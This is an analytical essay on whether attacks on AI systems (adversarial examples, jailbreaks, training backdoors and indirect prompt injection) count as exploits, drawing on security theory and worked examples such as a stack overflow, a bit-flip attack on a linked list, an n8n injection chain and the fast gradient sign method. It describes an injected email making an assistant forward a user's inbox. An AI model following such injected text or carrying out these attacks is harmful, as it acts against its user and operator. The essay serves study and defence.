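# Exploits and AI systems: what counts as exploiting a bug, and whether adversarial inputs do

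## What an exploit is and where an AI system can be attacked

In computer security, an exploit is an input, program or procedure that uses a vulnerability to make a system do something its designers did not intend. It can be a file, a network message, a web page, or a series of ordinary commands in an unexpected order. *Exploit*, a glossary entry from the Computer Science Teachers Association (CSTA), has nearly the same definition, except that the exploit takes advantage of "a bug or vulnerability". Bugs and vulnerabilities are different, and much of the disagreement about attacks on AI systems comes from this difference.

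### Bugs, weaknesses and vulnerabilities

A bug is a mistake in software or hardware that makes it behave differently from what its makers intended. Most bugs, such as a calendar printing the wrong weekday, have nothing to do with security. A weakness is a general type of mistake, such as failing to check the length of an input, that can lead to vulnerabilities. The US non-profit MITRE numbers these types in a public catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). A vulnerability is a condition in a particular system that lets someone break its security policy, meaning the rules about who may read, change or use what.

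The policy is usually not written down. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* calls it "generally implicit", meaning that it is found in the code or in the programmers' assumptions. The glossary gives the example of an application meant to let guests open files in only one directory. A guest who types a file path that leads outside that directory violates the policy, even if nobody wrote it down.

Security engineers classify the damage by what the system's owner loses. Confidentiality is lost when someone reads data they should not, integrity when someone alters data or behaviour, and availability when the system stops working for the people entitled to use it. *Bugs Framework (BF)* (Bojanova, 2024), a classification from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), links these losses to the typical failures of information exposure, data tampering and denial of service, respectively. Arbitrary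 code execution, where an attacker runs a program of their choosing on someone else's machine, can cause all three losses at once.

A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers know about before the software's maker does, so the maker has had zero days to write a patch. "Zero-day" can also mean an exploit of such a vulnerability.

### Does a vulnerability need a flaw?

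Authorities disagree about whether something has to be wrong with the product. *Vulnerability* is from the disclosure guide of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a long-standing clearing house for vulnerability reports at Carnegie Mellon University. Shirey's *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (2007) defines the vocabulary for people who write internet standards. The CVE Program runs Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public register that gives each disclosed vulnerability an identifier. The program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) bind the organisations that assign those identifiers.

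| Source | What makes a vulnerability | Must something be flawed? |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | "Conditions or behaviors" that let someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy" | No |
| Shirey | "A flaw or weakness" that someone could use to violate the security policy | Yes, but it may lie in how people run the system |
| Bojanova | A "causal chain of weaknesses" that begins with a bug or a hardware fault and ends in an exploitable error | Yes |
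| CVE Program | Weaknesses "in a Product" that harm confidentiality, integrity or availability; then, after a semicolon, CERT/CC's wording | Yes before the semicolon, no after it |

The choice of definition makes no difference for a missing length check, but it may matter for an encryption method that was sound when engineers chose it and that faster computers can now break, even though nobody has changed the code. CERT/CC's definition covers this case because its list of causes includes design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems and "environmental changes" as well as software defects. The CVE Program also allows it, and cites advances in computing power as something that can create a new vulnerability in an old product. Bojanova counts a wrong choice of encryption algorithm as a bug in the specification, which would cover this case only if a choice that was right at the time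 can become wrong years later.

A help desk that resets the password of anyone who phones and asks has a vulnerability under Shirey's definition, which extends to the "operation and management" of a system. The CVE rules do not count it because they cover only technical vulnerabilities in products.

The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability has changed. Its *Terminology* page of March 2021 required "a flaw" in a software, firmware, hardware or service component and did not mention policy. NVD's *Vulnerabilities* (2022), a page of the US National Vulnerability Database, quotes another CVE definition, a "weakness in the computational logic", and adds that the remedy typically involves changing code. The 2026 rules keep a similar requirement and put CERT/CC's sentence after it, without an "and" or "or" between them, so whether a case that meets only the second part qualifies is open to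 argument. The detailed rules lean towards the broader reading in places. Under them, the numbering organisations are to treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities and to consider whether a behaviour has a security impact, for which a "violation of security policy" is enough. The rules also forbid anyone from deciding a case solely on the basis that the product is AI.

No authority settles the definition. NIST's glossary page for *vulnerability* lists 18 definitions, from "an error, flaw, or mistake in computer software" to "the inability to withstand adversity", and NIST warns readers not to take the glossary's entries as "official" or "preferred".

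### A buffer overflow, byte by byte

The buffer overflow is the textbook exploit, and it is simple enough to explain in full. When a program calls a function, the processor stores the return address, which is where the program will resume once the function finishes. It keeps this address in a region of memory called the stack, close to the function's temporary data.

Suppose a function in a networked sensor reads a device name from an incoming message. The programmer has set aside a 16-byte buffer for the name. The next 8 bytes in memory hold a saved pointer, which the calling function needs to find its own variables again, and the 8 bytes after those hold the return address. The function copies all the bytes in the message to memory, starting at the beginning of the buffer, without checking whether there are more than 16.

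| Bytes of the input | Where they land | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | The buffer | None; this is what the programmer meant |
| 17 to 24 | The saved pointer | The calling function will look for its variables in the wrong place |
| 25 to 32 | The return address | The processor will continue from whatever address these bytes spell |

A 16-byte name does no harm, but a 20-byte name overwrites half of the saved pointer, and the program will probably misbehave a moment later. A 32-byte input overwrites the saved pointer and the whole return address. If all 32 bytes are the letter A, which the machine stores as hexadecimal 41, the return address becomes 4141414141414141. There is no code at that address, so the program crashes and its owner loses availability.

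An attacker who wants more than a crash fills the first 24 bytes with machine instructions and the last 8 with the address where the buffer begins. The function finishes, the processor reads the return address, jumps to the buffer and starts executing the device name. (Theorists say that the attacker is programming a "weird machine", an unintended computer that appears once a program enters a state nobody designed.)

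The bug here is the missing comparison with 16. The weakness is the type of bug, in this case a stack-based buffer overflow, which is number 121 in MITRE's catalogue. The vulnerability is that anyone who can send this particular sensor a message can overwrite a return address. The exploit is the 32-byte input. Its first 24 bytes are the payload, the instructions that do what the attacker wants once the exploit has gained control. Another attacker could keep the same 8-byte address and use different instructions.

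The same bug might not be a vulnerability. If the sensor read only names burned into it at the factory, the comparison would still be missing, but no outsider could supply a seventeenth byte.

The weakness is old and still common. GCVE's *Stack-based Buffer Overflow*, a page in a public vulnerability database, counts 5,837 vulnerabilities of this type. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page describes one from September 2026 that closely matches the example above. A Bosch motion-sensor product accepts a debugging message whose length byte can exceed 16, and the extra data overwrites the saved return address. The product then passes the overfilled buffer to a logging function that interprets formatting commands, so an attacker could run code on the chip or crash it.

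Even here the policy is unwritten. Cybersecurity Help's *CWE-121*, a copy of the catalogue's entry, describes running arbitrary code as "usually outside the scope of a program's implicit security policy". No sensor specification contains a rule against running device names as programs, though everyone agrees that they should not be run.

### Fixes, and chains of exploits

In the terms of Bojanova's *BF Software Security Concepts*, the overflow is a sequence in which each error becomes the faulty input of the next operation. The missing check lets through a wrong size, the wrong size moves a pointer past the end of the buffer, and writing there is the final error. What the attacker does with that error is the failure. Bojanova says that fixing the bug resolves a vulnerability, while fixing a later fault in most cases only mitigates it. Here, adding the comparison with 16 removes the vulnerability.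 Forbidding the processor to execute anything stored on the stack only makes it harder to exploit, since the overflow still happens and an attacker can aim the return address at code already in the program.

Such sequences can be longer and less obvious. BadAlloc is a pattern behind more than 25 CVE entries for memory allocators, the routines that give programs memory. The allocator fails to check a requested size against the largest number the machine can hold, which on a 32-bit system is 2³² − 1, or 4,294,967,295. If a program requests 4,294,967,290 bytes and the allocator adds 16 for its own bookkeeping, the sum wraps around past zero to 10. The program receives a 10-byte block, uses it as if it were the size requested, and writes far past its end. Bojanova counts five weaknesses in this vulnerability.

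An exploit chain is several exploits used in sequence, each giving the access that the next one needs. Attackers can rarely avoid chains on current operating systems, which shuffle the layout of memory every time a program starts, place a secret value in front of the return address and check it before the function returns, and restrict where the program may jump. IEEE, the engineers' professional body, describes attackers responding to these defences by linking several smaller weaknesses. Someone attacking the sensor on such a system would first need a different exploit that leaks an address, to know what to write in bytes 25 to 32. Heartbleed, a famous vulnerability of 2014, allowed leaks of this general kind because a missing check let outsiders read memory beyond the end of a buffer. After the leak and the attack on the sensor, a third exploit might turn control of one program into control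 of the whole device.

### The layers of an AI system

Everything so far also applies to AI systems, which are computers running programs, but one component, the model, is produced by training rather than written by a programmer. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) reports on a July 2022 workshop of security specialists, machine-learning researchers and lawyers. It uses "AI model" only for the parameters that training produces, and "AI system" for the model and everything around it, including the sensors and hardware. Dividing the system into four layers makes an attack easier to follow.

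The lowest layer is the hardware, which consists of processors (mostly graphics chips) and their memory. Attackers can disturb the memory to change a stored binary digit, which is called a bit flip, or learn secrets from side channels such as how long a computation takes.

The framework and serving code run on top of it. The framework is a library, such as PyTorch, that turns a model's description into arithmetic the chips can perform. The serving code accepts requests over a network, queues them and returns the answers. All of this is conventional software, and any part of it may lack a length check.

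The next layer is the trained weights, or parameters, which number in the billions in a large language model. Training starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them repeatedly until the model's outputs fit its examples or earn a good score. Developers choose the data, the scoring and the procedure, but not the individual weights. The file contains no line such as "refuse requests for explosives" that someone could inspect for mistakes.

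The application sits on top and controls what the model receives and what happens to its output. An agent is the combination of a model and an application that lets it take actions through tools, such as sending email or running commands, and feeds the results back to it for the next step.

A single request passes through all four. Suppose someone asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. The application fetches the messages and joins them with the developer's instructions and the user's request into one long text. The serving code splits this text into tokens, which are numbered fragments of words. The framework sets up the calculation that combines those numbers with the weights, and the hardware carries it out, producing a score for every possible next token. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. If the finished output contains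 a command to a tool, such as one to send a reply, the application executes it.

An outsider could interfere at any point on this route. A bit flip could alter a weight, which violates integrity. An over-read in the serving code could expose one customer's mail to another, which violates confidentiality. The outsider could also leave the weights and serving code alone and send the user an email.

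### Inputs that mislead a working model

An adversarial input is any input that someone crafts to make a model behave against its designers' intent. Researchers first studied a narrower kind, the adversarial example, which is an input changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misclassifies it. For example, a car's camera system might classify an altered stop sign as a speed limit sign. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse.

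Prompt injection is text that an application supplies as data but a language model treats as an instruction. It is indirect when the text arrives in a third party's content, such as an email containing an instruction to forward the rest of the inbox to a stranger. The victim of a jailbreak is usually the developer, whose rules the user bypasses, whereas indirect injection makes the assistant act against its own user.

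A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The attacker needs access at that stage, for example to add doctored examples to the training data.

Musser and colleagues call such weaknesses vulnerabilities, using CERT/CC's definition, which does not require a defect. They also list ways in which these differ from vulnerabilities that a patch can fix. They arise from the interaction between the training data and the training algorithm, so developers can hardly predict them before training the model. Repairing one, where that is possible, may mean retraining the model at considerable expense, and the retrained model may do worse on ordinary inputs. An attack may also stop working when the developer next updates the model, or fail against a copy that someone has tuned for another purpose. Workshop participants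 expected, among other consequences, that developers will keep systems online while knowing that they are vulnerable, and try to limit the damage.

They also report deep uncertainty about what counts. A person who wears sunglasses may defeat a face-recognition system, and so may a person who wears spectacles with a pattern computed to defeat it. The system fails in both cases, so it is hard to distinguish them by looking at the system. The workshop's report acknowledges that this problem is not unique to AI. Conventional software has a similar one in "business logic" problems, a term that MITRE discourages but defines. Identifying these requires knowing what the product is for, because the operations "do not produce clear errors or undefined behavior at the code level".

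Bojanova's method finds a bug by working backwards from the failure to an improper operation. In the hardware and the serving code, that search ends at a specific fault, either a memory cell that lost its value or a comparison that nobody wrote. With the misread stop sign, it finds no such fault, because the camera recorded the image faithfully, every multiplication gave the right product, and the file holds exactly the weights that training produced. One could blame the weights or the training objective and call that a defect of specification. One could also hold that nothing is defective and that the system merely fails to enforce a policy its owners had in mind. An adversarial input can succeed while every line of code runs correctly, and whether it exploits anything depends on which of these accounts is right.

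## Theories of exploitation and how far they fit a trained model

Whether a misread stop sign is a defect depends on what the system should have been. Ordinary software raised the same difficulty earlier. Exploit writers had decades of working techniques but no agreed account of what they were doing. The slides of *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks* (Dullien, 2016) list some definitions then in circulation, including "I recognize an exploit when I see it" and "When you overwrite EIP" (the register that holds the address of the processor's next instruction). Thomas Dullien, a security researcher, complains that nobody can use definitions like these to settle whether, say, a single wrong bit in memory is exploitable.

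### Exploits as programs

The phrase "weird machine" comes from a 2009 talk, according to *What are Weird Machines?*, a page at Dartmouth College. In *Exploit Programming*, Bratus, Locasto and colleagues (2011) explain the idea through the history of attacks on memory. In a buffer overflow like the one in the sensor, they focus less on the attacker's instructions than on the program's own code, which copies those instructions into memory and jumps to them. In 1997 an exploit writer known as Solar Designer made more use of the target's code. The input contained no instructions, only a fake stack that made the function "return" into a library routine that starts a command shell. By 2000 others were chaining several such routines.

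Bratus and colleagues call the borrowed pieces "weird instructions". One comes from a memory allocator that keeps its list of free blocks as pointers stored next to the program's data. An overflow can overwrite those pointers. When the program later frees the block, the allocator's list-maintenance code copies four bytes to an address, both chosen by the attacker. The attacker can therefore use that code as a "move" instruction. A set of these instructions makes a machine, and the exploit is a program for it, written in input data.

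A working exploit is therefore a constructive proof that the target can perform a computation that people thought impossible, just as producing a number with some property proves that such numbers exist. Bratus and colleagues mean "proof" strictly, and describe exploits as the counterpart of formal proofs that software is correct. They call a successful exploit "evidence of someone's incorrect assumptions about the computational nature of the system".

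The account does not require a coding mistake. The hidden machine may come from a bug, an unforeseen consequence of the design, or interactions between programs. A stop sign crafted to make a car misread it seems to qualify, since somebody assumed that the car would read it correctly. But the answer depends on whose assumptions count, because the carmaker may have made that assumption while a researcher who studies adversarial examples would not have. An ordinary misreading of a blurred sign also violates the carmaker's assumption, and nobody calls that an exploit. The account therefore needs a fixed standard of what the system was supposed to do.

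### Intended machines and weird states

*Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (Dullien, 2017) judges software against the machine the developer wanted, because one cannot say what a flaw is without saying what the flawless version would have been. Dullien calls this the intended machine, and it is free of bugs by definition. It is a finite-state machine, meaning a set of states with a rule that gives the next state and the output for each combination of state and input. Real computers have finite memory, so some machine of this kind, possibly an enormous one, describes any program. Since the developer has only a general-purpose computer, programming consists of writing an emulator for the intended machine.

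While the emulator runs, every state of the computer belongs to one of three groups:

- A sane state represents a state of the intended machine. Many computer states can represent the same intended state, for example when the same records lie in memory in a different order.
- A transitory state occurs halfway through an update. It always leads to the sane state that the update was meant to reach, whatever further input arrives, and before the program outputs anything.
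- A weird state is any other state. It means nothing in terms of the intended machine.

Programming mistakes, hardware faults and corrupted copies of the program can all put the computer into a weird state. The program usually doesn't detect this, so it keeps applying updates written for sane states, and these generally produce another weird state. The attacker's inputs select which updates run. Dullien calls this a weird machine, whose instructions are the intended machine's transitions and whose program is the stream of inputs.

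Dullien points out that a developer sees a program operating on input data, while an attacker sees input operating on the contents of memory, and that these two views are always mathematically equivalent. The input's effect on memory does no harm while the computer stays in sane states, because inputs can then only move it to states the developer intended.

Exploitation has three steps. The attacker chooses a suitable sane state (setup), moves the computer from there into a weird state (instantiation), and sends inputs that drive the weird machine until it violates a security property of the intended machine (programming). A computer can be in a weird state without being exploited, as long as no security property is violated. How much the weird machine can compute doesn't matter either. Some academic papers show that an attack technique is Turing-complete, meaning that it can express any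 computation, but Dullien considers this the wrong test because a machine can be that powerful and still leak nothing. Finally, a security property must be a true statement about the intended machine. This condition causes problems for a trained model, though it seems to cause none for a conventional program.

### One secret-keeper, written twice

Dullien's example is a program that stores up to 5,000 pairs of a password and a secret, both nonzero 32-bit numbers. When someone sends an unknown password with a secret, the program stores the pair. When someone sends a known password, it outputs the matching secret and deletes the pair. The security property is that an attacker who sends *n* messages can do no better than guessing, which gives a probability of at most *n*/2³² of obtaining another person's secret.

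Dullien then gives the attacker an unrealistically strong power. The attacker may stop the program once at any moment, flip any one bit in memory outside the first seven cells (which stand for the processor's registers), and let the program continue.

One version of the program keeps its pairs in a flat array, a row of cells that it searches from the beginning every time. The other uses linked lists, in which each entry has a third cell holding the address of the next entry. Linked lists are more efficient, and most programmers would choose them, but an attacker can exploit the version that uses them by flipping a single bit.

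The attacker stores three pairs and the defender stores one. The attacker then retrieves two of the three and puts two new pairs into the space this frees. Counting the storage cells from 0, the last of the new pairs and the defender's entry now lie side by side:

| Cell | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flip | Attacker's password | Attacker's secret | Next address | Defender's password | Defender's secret | Next address |
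| How the program reads cells 7 to 9 after the flip | | "Password" | "Secret" | "Next address" | | |
| After the attacker's next message | | | | 12 | Defender's secret | |

Another entry in the list holds the address 6, which is 110 in binary. The attacker flips its last bit, making it 7, so the program now treats an entry as starting at cell 7, one cell too late. The attacker chose the number in cell 7 and can send it as a password. The program finds a match, outputs the number in cell 8, and returns the supposed entry to its list of free space. To do that, it writes 12, the address of the next free entry, into the supposed entry's third cell, cell 9. This overwrites the defender's password with 12, so the attacker can send 12 and receive the defender's secret.

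After the flip, the attacker sent two ordinary messages, and the program ran its own code in the normal order. Defences that restrict where a program may jump would not have blocked this.

The flat array contains no addresses, so a flip can only change the content of a pair. Dullien shows case by case that an attacker who cannot flip bits can obtain the same output with at most 10,000 extra messages, most of which fill empty slots and clear them again. If the flip changes a stored password, an attacker who knew the old password could have retrieved the pair and stored it again under the new one. An attacker who did not know the old password does not know the new one either. Some flips produce a weird state, such as two pairs with the same password, but the program returns to a sane state as soon as somebody uses that password.

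The flip therefore gives the attacker at most 10,000 extra guesses out of 4.3 billion, or about one chance in 430,000. Dullien ends with a slightly stronger claim, that the attacker gains not even a single bit of advantage. The arithmetic supports this for attacks of at least 10,000 messages, but only the weaker bound for shorter ones. Under either bound, the attacker gains far less than with the linked list.

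Dullien distinguishes unexploitable programs from correct ones. No sequence of inputs can put a provably correct program into a weird state, whereas an unexploitable program can enter weird states as long as all those a given attacker can reach lead back to harmless states. The proof for the flat array also depends on the attacker, since it covers only a single bit flip.

### What did the designers of a neural network intend?

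The secret-keeper's intended machine is obvious and fits in a small diagram. A neural network has at least three candidates for its intended machine: the function its weights compute, the task its designer meant it to do, and its operator's security policy.

If the software's job is to compute the model's function, *f*, then an adversarial example is not an exploit. Such an example adds a small *d* to an input *x* so that *f*(*x* + *d*) differs from *f*(*x*). The software computes *f* for the altered input exactly as it does for the original, and every state on the way is sane or transitory. No weird state occurs, so there is no weird machine. An overflow in the serving code or a bit flip in a stored weight still counts as an exploit, because each makes the computer do something other than compute *f*. The distinction is clear, and an engineer can check it by running the same weights on a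 second computer.

Nobody intended *f*, since developers do not choose the individual weights. If whatever training produces is the intended machine, a trained model can never be wrong. Even a backdoor is part of *f*, so someone who triggers it would be using the product as intended. Under Dullien's condition on security properties, "The model refuses requests for explosives" cannot be a security property of *f* if even one prompt gets an answer, because the statement is then false of *f*. Taking *f* as the standard therefore keeps jailbreaks from counting as exploits only because it removes the rule they break.

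Suppose instead that the intended machine is the task itself, for instance a machine that outputs "stop" for every picture of a stop sign. Training has produced a faulty emulator of this machine, and the altered sign reveals the fault. But "speed limit" is a sane state of the intended machine, which enters it whenever it is shown a real speed limit sign, and Dullien's definition requires a weird state. The car has reached a sane state by a wrong transition, much as the flat array does when a flip turns one stored password into another.

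Counting the picture as part of the state solves this, because the intended machine never combines a stop sign with the answer "speed limit". This is rather artificial for a camera system that discards each picture after labelling it, but natural for a language model, because each output becomes part of the next input. After a successful jailbreak, the input contains a forbidden request and the beginning of a helpful reply. The intended assistant has no such state, yet the model continues from it, and the user's further prompts steer what it writes next. This is close to what Dullien means by programming a weird machine. The resemblance may extend to the weights, since *Unnatural language processing* (2023) found signs of a separate, accidental pathway for machine-generated gibberish prompts.

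Choosing the task as the standard has drawbacks too. Every ordinary mistake becomes a weird state, so a classifier enters weird states regularly even without an attacker, and only the security property distinguishes an exploit from an error. The intended machine is also hard to define. Dullien accepts that real specifications are often missing or incomplete, but people train networks largely because they cannot write the specification. Reasonable people may disagree, for example, about what a half-covered sign shows. A proof like the one for the flat array is infeasible, because Dullien had only a few kinds of bit flip to examine, whereas a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 tokens.

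The remaining option is to define the intended machine by the operator's policy, as any machine that keeps the rules, such as an email assistant that never sends a message its user did not ask for. An email that makes the assistant forward the inbox is then an exploit, while a wrong date in a summary is a mistake. This definition probably matches everyday usage best, but it merges Dullien's two requirements, a weird state and a broken security property, into one. The theory of states then adds nothing, and what remains is essentially CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability. Because policies differ, the same prompt to the same model can be an exploit at one company and normal use at another.

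A policy for a language model also has to account for chance. These systems usually pick each token at random from the likely ones, so a forbidden answer may occasionally follow an innocent question. The secret-keeper's security property allows for luck, since it promises only that no strategy for getting the secret beats guessing. An operator could similarly promise that no prompt raises the rate of forbidden answers above one in a million. Asking the same question a million times would then be a kind of guessing, and a crafted prompt that works half the time would be an exploit. Without a limit like this, it is unclear whether a prompt that works once in 500 attempts is an exploit.

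The table shows how the candidates sort some cases. Exploitation additionally requires an attacker and a broken security property.

| Does the system enter a weird state when... | Intended: the function the weights compute | Intended: the designer's task | Intended: the operator's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| an overflow in the serving code runs an attacker's instructions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| a bit flip in a weight produces a wrong label? | Yes | Yes, if the state includes the picture | If a rule covers wrong labels |
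| the car misreads a sign that someone has altered? | No | Yes, if the state includes the picture | If a rule covers wrong labels |
| the car misreads a blurred sign? | No | Yes, if the state includes the picture | If a rule covers wrong labels |
| a trigger sets off a backdoor from training? | No | Yes | If the behaviour breaks a rule |
| an email makes the assistant forward the inbox? | No | Yes | Yes |

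### Is prompt injection present by design?

Dullien presented the theory as a partial one. In the abstract of a talk with the same title as the paper, Dullien (2018) says the approach centres on memory corruption and extends to many other programming mistakes, but does not address side channels, protocol weaknesses, or "security problems that are present by design".

Dullien's security properties exclude side channels because they concern states, inputs and outputs, but not the time a computation takes. *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (Paykin, Mertens and colleagues, 2019) includes timing by changing the standard of comparison. It compares a program in a high-level language, whose rules define what can happen, with the compiled version that actually runs. An attack is an exploit if it makes the compiled program behave in a way that no code written in that language could make the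 original program behave.

Their timing example is a password checker that compares a guess letter by letter and returns at the first mismatch, so a guess with more correct letters at the start takes longer to fail. The attacker can also learn the password's length from timing. Finding an eight-letter password over a 26-letter alphabet then takes at most 208 guesses, compared with up to 209 billion by blind guessing. In the original language, the attacker sees only "accepted" or "rejected", so no program written in it could find the password so fast.

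Prompt injection raises the question of whether a model that follows injected text is working as designed. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier, who says of language models that "the data affects the code" and calls this "a feature, not a bug". Users want a model that changes its behaviour according to what it reads. *Imprompt* (Wu, Yang and Murali, 2026) treats prompts as programs, with a language for writing them, compilers and type checks. If the product is a machine that people program with text, then text that programs it does not put it into a weird state.

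This also weakens the popular analogy between prompt injection and memory corruption. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) makes the comparison because in both cases the attacker has broad freedom to write any valid input. In Dullien's example, every user has that freedom, and it does no harm by itself. Memory corruption is dangerous because it lets an attacker reach states that valid inputs should never reach. Whether an injected email does the same depends on what the intended machine is.

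A better comparison is with SQL injection, an attack on databases that Paykin and colleagues use as an example. A programmer wants a page that takes a user's number and shows that user's record. The running version builds a database command that includes whatever the visitor types. A visitor who types "0 OR true" gets every user's record. Databases are meant to execute commands, so at the level of the database the problem is present by design. Security people still readily call this an exploit, because the page was supposed to show only one record.

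The email assistant has the same structure. Its model is designed to follow instructions in text, but the assistant's developer intended instructions to come only from the user and emails to be material for summaries. The behavior that prompt injection relies on is therefore by design in the model but not in the application, and Dullien's exclusion covers prompt injection only if one considers the model alone.

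Paykin and colleagues' test is sharper. It compares the real assistant with the one its developer had in mind, in which the summarising step can output only text and only the user can start the sending step. An email that makes the real assistant send a message is an exploit, because no email could do that in the intended version. An email that only makes the summary false is not an exploit, because the summarising step may output any text. This second result is slightly odd, and the victim might well disagree with it. Paykin and colleagues concede a similar gap in their framework, under which a program that stores its users' passwords unencrypted counts as unexploitable.

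The comparison with SQL fails when it comes to fixing the flaw. SQL has a grammar, so software can mark exactly where the command ends and the visitor's data begins. Schneier holds that language models have no such separation. Researchers quoted by Willison (2026) argue that the boundaries between roles in a model, such as user and quoted document, are continuous, and they expect defence to remain a "perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models learn to distinguish roles properly. If they are right, there is no precise point at which a model stops treating an email as data and starts following it as instructions. Dullien's definition requires every state to be sane, transitory or weird, so anyone applying it to such a model would have to choose where to draw the line.

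### Correct parts and an unintended whole

Some authors look for weird machines in the software around the model rather than in the model itself. In *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, von Hippel and Miyazono point to the parsers that turn a model's output into structured data and to the tools that the model can call. An attacker might use prompt injection to make the model produce a malformed object that exploits a flaw in the parser. The model only carries the payload, and the last step, triggering the parser's flaw, is an exploit whichever intended machine one picks. At one company that hosts models, about 21% of requests asked for structured output and 33% involved tool calls, so the opportunity for such attacks is common. However, the attacks they describe are partly hypothetical.

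In September 2026, Cohen and Fogel of the security vendor Pillar Security published *Weird Machine Compositors*, which examines the platform n8n. More than 230,000 organisations use n8n to connect web forms, databases, email and AI models into automatic workflows. Users write short expressions between double braces, and the platform evaluates them.

Suppose a business uses n8n to build a form that asks for a name and then shows "Thank you, {{Name}}!" One stage of the software replaces {{Name}} with whatever the visitor typed, correctly treating it as plain text. A later stage computes anything it finds between double braces in the finished page, which is also correct as long as only the business writes expressions. If a visitor enters an expression in double braces as their name, the first stage inserts it as text and the second stage runs it. The visitor needs no account. The expression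 can leak the workflow's data, and combined with an escape from the sandbox meant to confine expressions, it can run commands on the server. From there, Cohen and Fogel could decrypt every stored credential and reroute the organisation's calls to AI providers through their own server.

Cohen and Fogel conclude that neither stage is vulnerable alone and that the weird machine exists only in the combination. Dullien's theory can accommodate this if both stages together count as the emulator. In the form as intended, a visitor's name is always text, so a server about to evaluate a name as an expression is in a weird state. Cohen and Fogel present composition as an extension of earlier work on single programs, but Bratus and colleagues had already listed it as a source of weird machines in 2011. Cohen and Fogel add a very clear example. n8n fixed the problem by deleting the second stage, and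 lost no features because the first had already evaluated every legitimate expression. Each stage worked as it should, but running both was a mistake that a developer could find and remove.

The sandbox gives a rougher picture. It rewrites dangerous pieces of an expression, and its rewriting code handles 25 of the 72 kinds of syntax element in JavaScript. Cohen and Fogel call the other 47 the weird machine's instruction set, but they confirmed an attack through only one of these, so 47 is a count of places to look. The sequence of repairs is better evidence. They reported one escape on 21 December 2025, n8n patched it within 48 hours, and they had another on 24 December. In January n8n added nine further protections, which act only when an expression runs. In February a single expression avoided them all by escaping while the platform was still compiling it. Dullien had argued that a defence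 against one particular technique adds only one round of work for the attacker. Three rounds against one product fit that prediction, but they do not prove Cohen and Fogel's claim that the approach is unfixable.

None of these exploits needs a language model, and Cohen and Fogel leave open whether the argument still holds when one of the stages is a model. It might apply to the email assistant, where the application joins the texts as written, the model follows an instruction as trained, and the mail tool sends what it receives. But this is a case of correct parts only if the model's intended machine is the function its weights compute, rather than the task.

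### Consistency and frequency

A theory of this kind can show when someone is using two definitions at once. A vendor who says that an altered stop sign exploits nothing, because the software computed the right function, must say the same of a triggered backdoor and of an email that makes an assistant empty the inbox. Someone who calls SQL injection an exploit because the page was never meant to show every record has little reason not to call an email that commands the assistant an exploit too. Anyone who appeals to the designer's task also needs a security property to explain why not every blurred photograph counts as an exploit.

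The theory cannot show how often attacks succeed, so those rates have to come from experiments. The proof about the flat array holds regardless of how often memory bits flip, and the exploit of the linked list assumes an attacker who can choose the exact bit, which may be hard on real hardware. Similarly, an injected email that works on one assistant in a million satisfies the definition as fully as one that works on all of them.

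## Experiments with inputs and training data crafted against models

Whether a misread stop sign counts as an exploit is a matter of definition, but how often such misreadings happen and whether anyone can prevent them depend on the models. Researchers have deliberately attacked neural networks for more than a decade, and they designed some of their experiments to test whether adversarial examples are bugs.

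### Small changes that add up

A classifier's loss, *L*(*x*, *y*), is a number that rises as the model's answer for the input *x* gets further from the correct label *y*. A training program adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss on a fixed set of examples. An attacker making an adversarial example leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the input to raise the loss. The attacker looks for the change *d* that makes *L*(*x* + *d*, *y*) as large as possible without changing any input value by more than a small bound, ε. If the inputs are pixel brightnesses and ε is small enough, the picture looks the same to a person.

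Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a label of the attacker's choice. The search was slow, but it worked for every network and image they tried. They made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a series of photographs "ostrich". *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) describes earlier attacks on learned classifiers. In 2004, researchers were already defeating spam filters by editing the text of emails, though they did not try to keep the edits small.

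Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a much cheaper way, which they called the fast gradient sign method:

*d* = ε × sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*, *y*))

The gradient, ∇ₓ*L*, gives the rate at which the loss rises as each input value increases. The attacker uses only the signs of these rates, adding ε to each input value with a positive rate and subtracting ε from each with a negative one. This takes about as much computation as one step of training. A stronger version, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the process in small steps and, after each one, moves the input back within the bound if it has left it.

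A linear classifier shows why such small changes are enough. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get a score, *s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ. Suppose a positive score means "stop sign". An attacker who can change each input by at most ε lowers the score most by subtracting ε from inputs with positive weights and adding ε to inputs with negative weights. Each change lowers the score by ε times the absolute value of the weight, so changing *n* inputs with an average absolute weight of *m* lowers it by ε*mn*. For 1,000 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.1 and a change of 0.01 per input, the score falls by 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1.0. A sign that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4 and is no longer classified as a stop sign. With 10,000 inputs, the same change per input would lower the score by 10.

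Random noise of the same size does almost nothing, because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel. If all 1,000 weights have a size of 0.1, random changes of 0.01 typically shift the score by about 0.03, roughly a thirtieth as much as the crafted change. In experiments, Szegedy and colleagues added noise to handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, and their network still classified 51% correctly. Crafted changes about sixteen times smaller reduced its accuracy to 0%.

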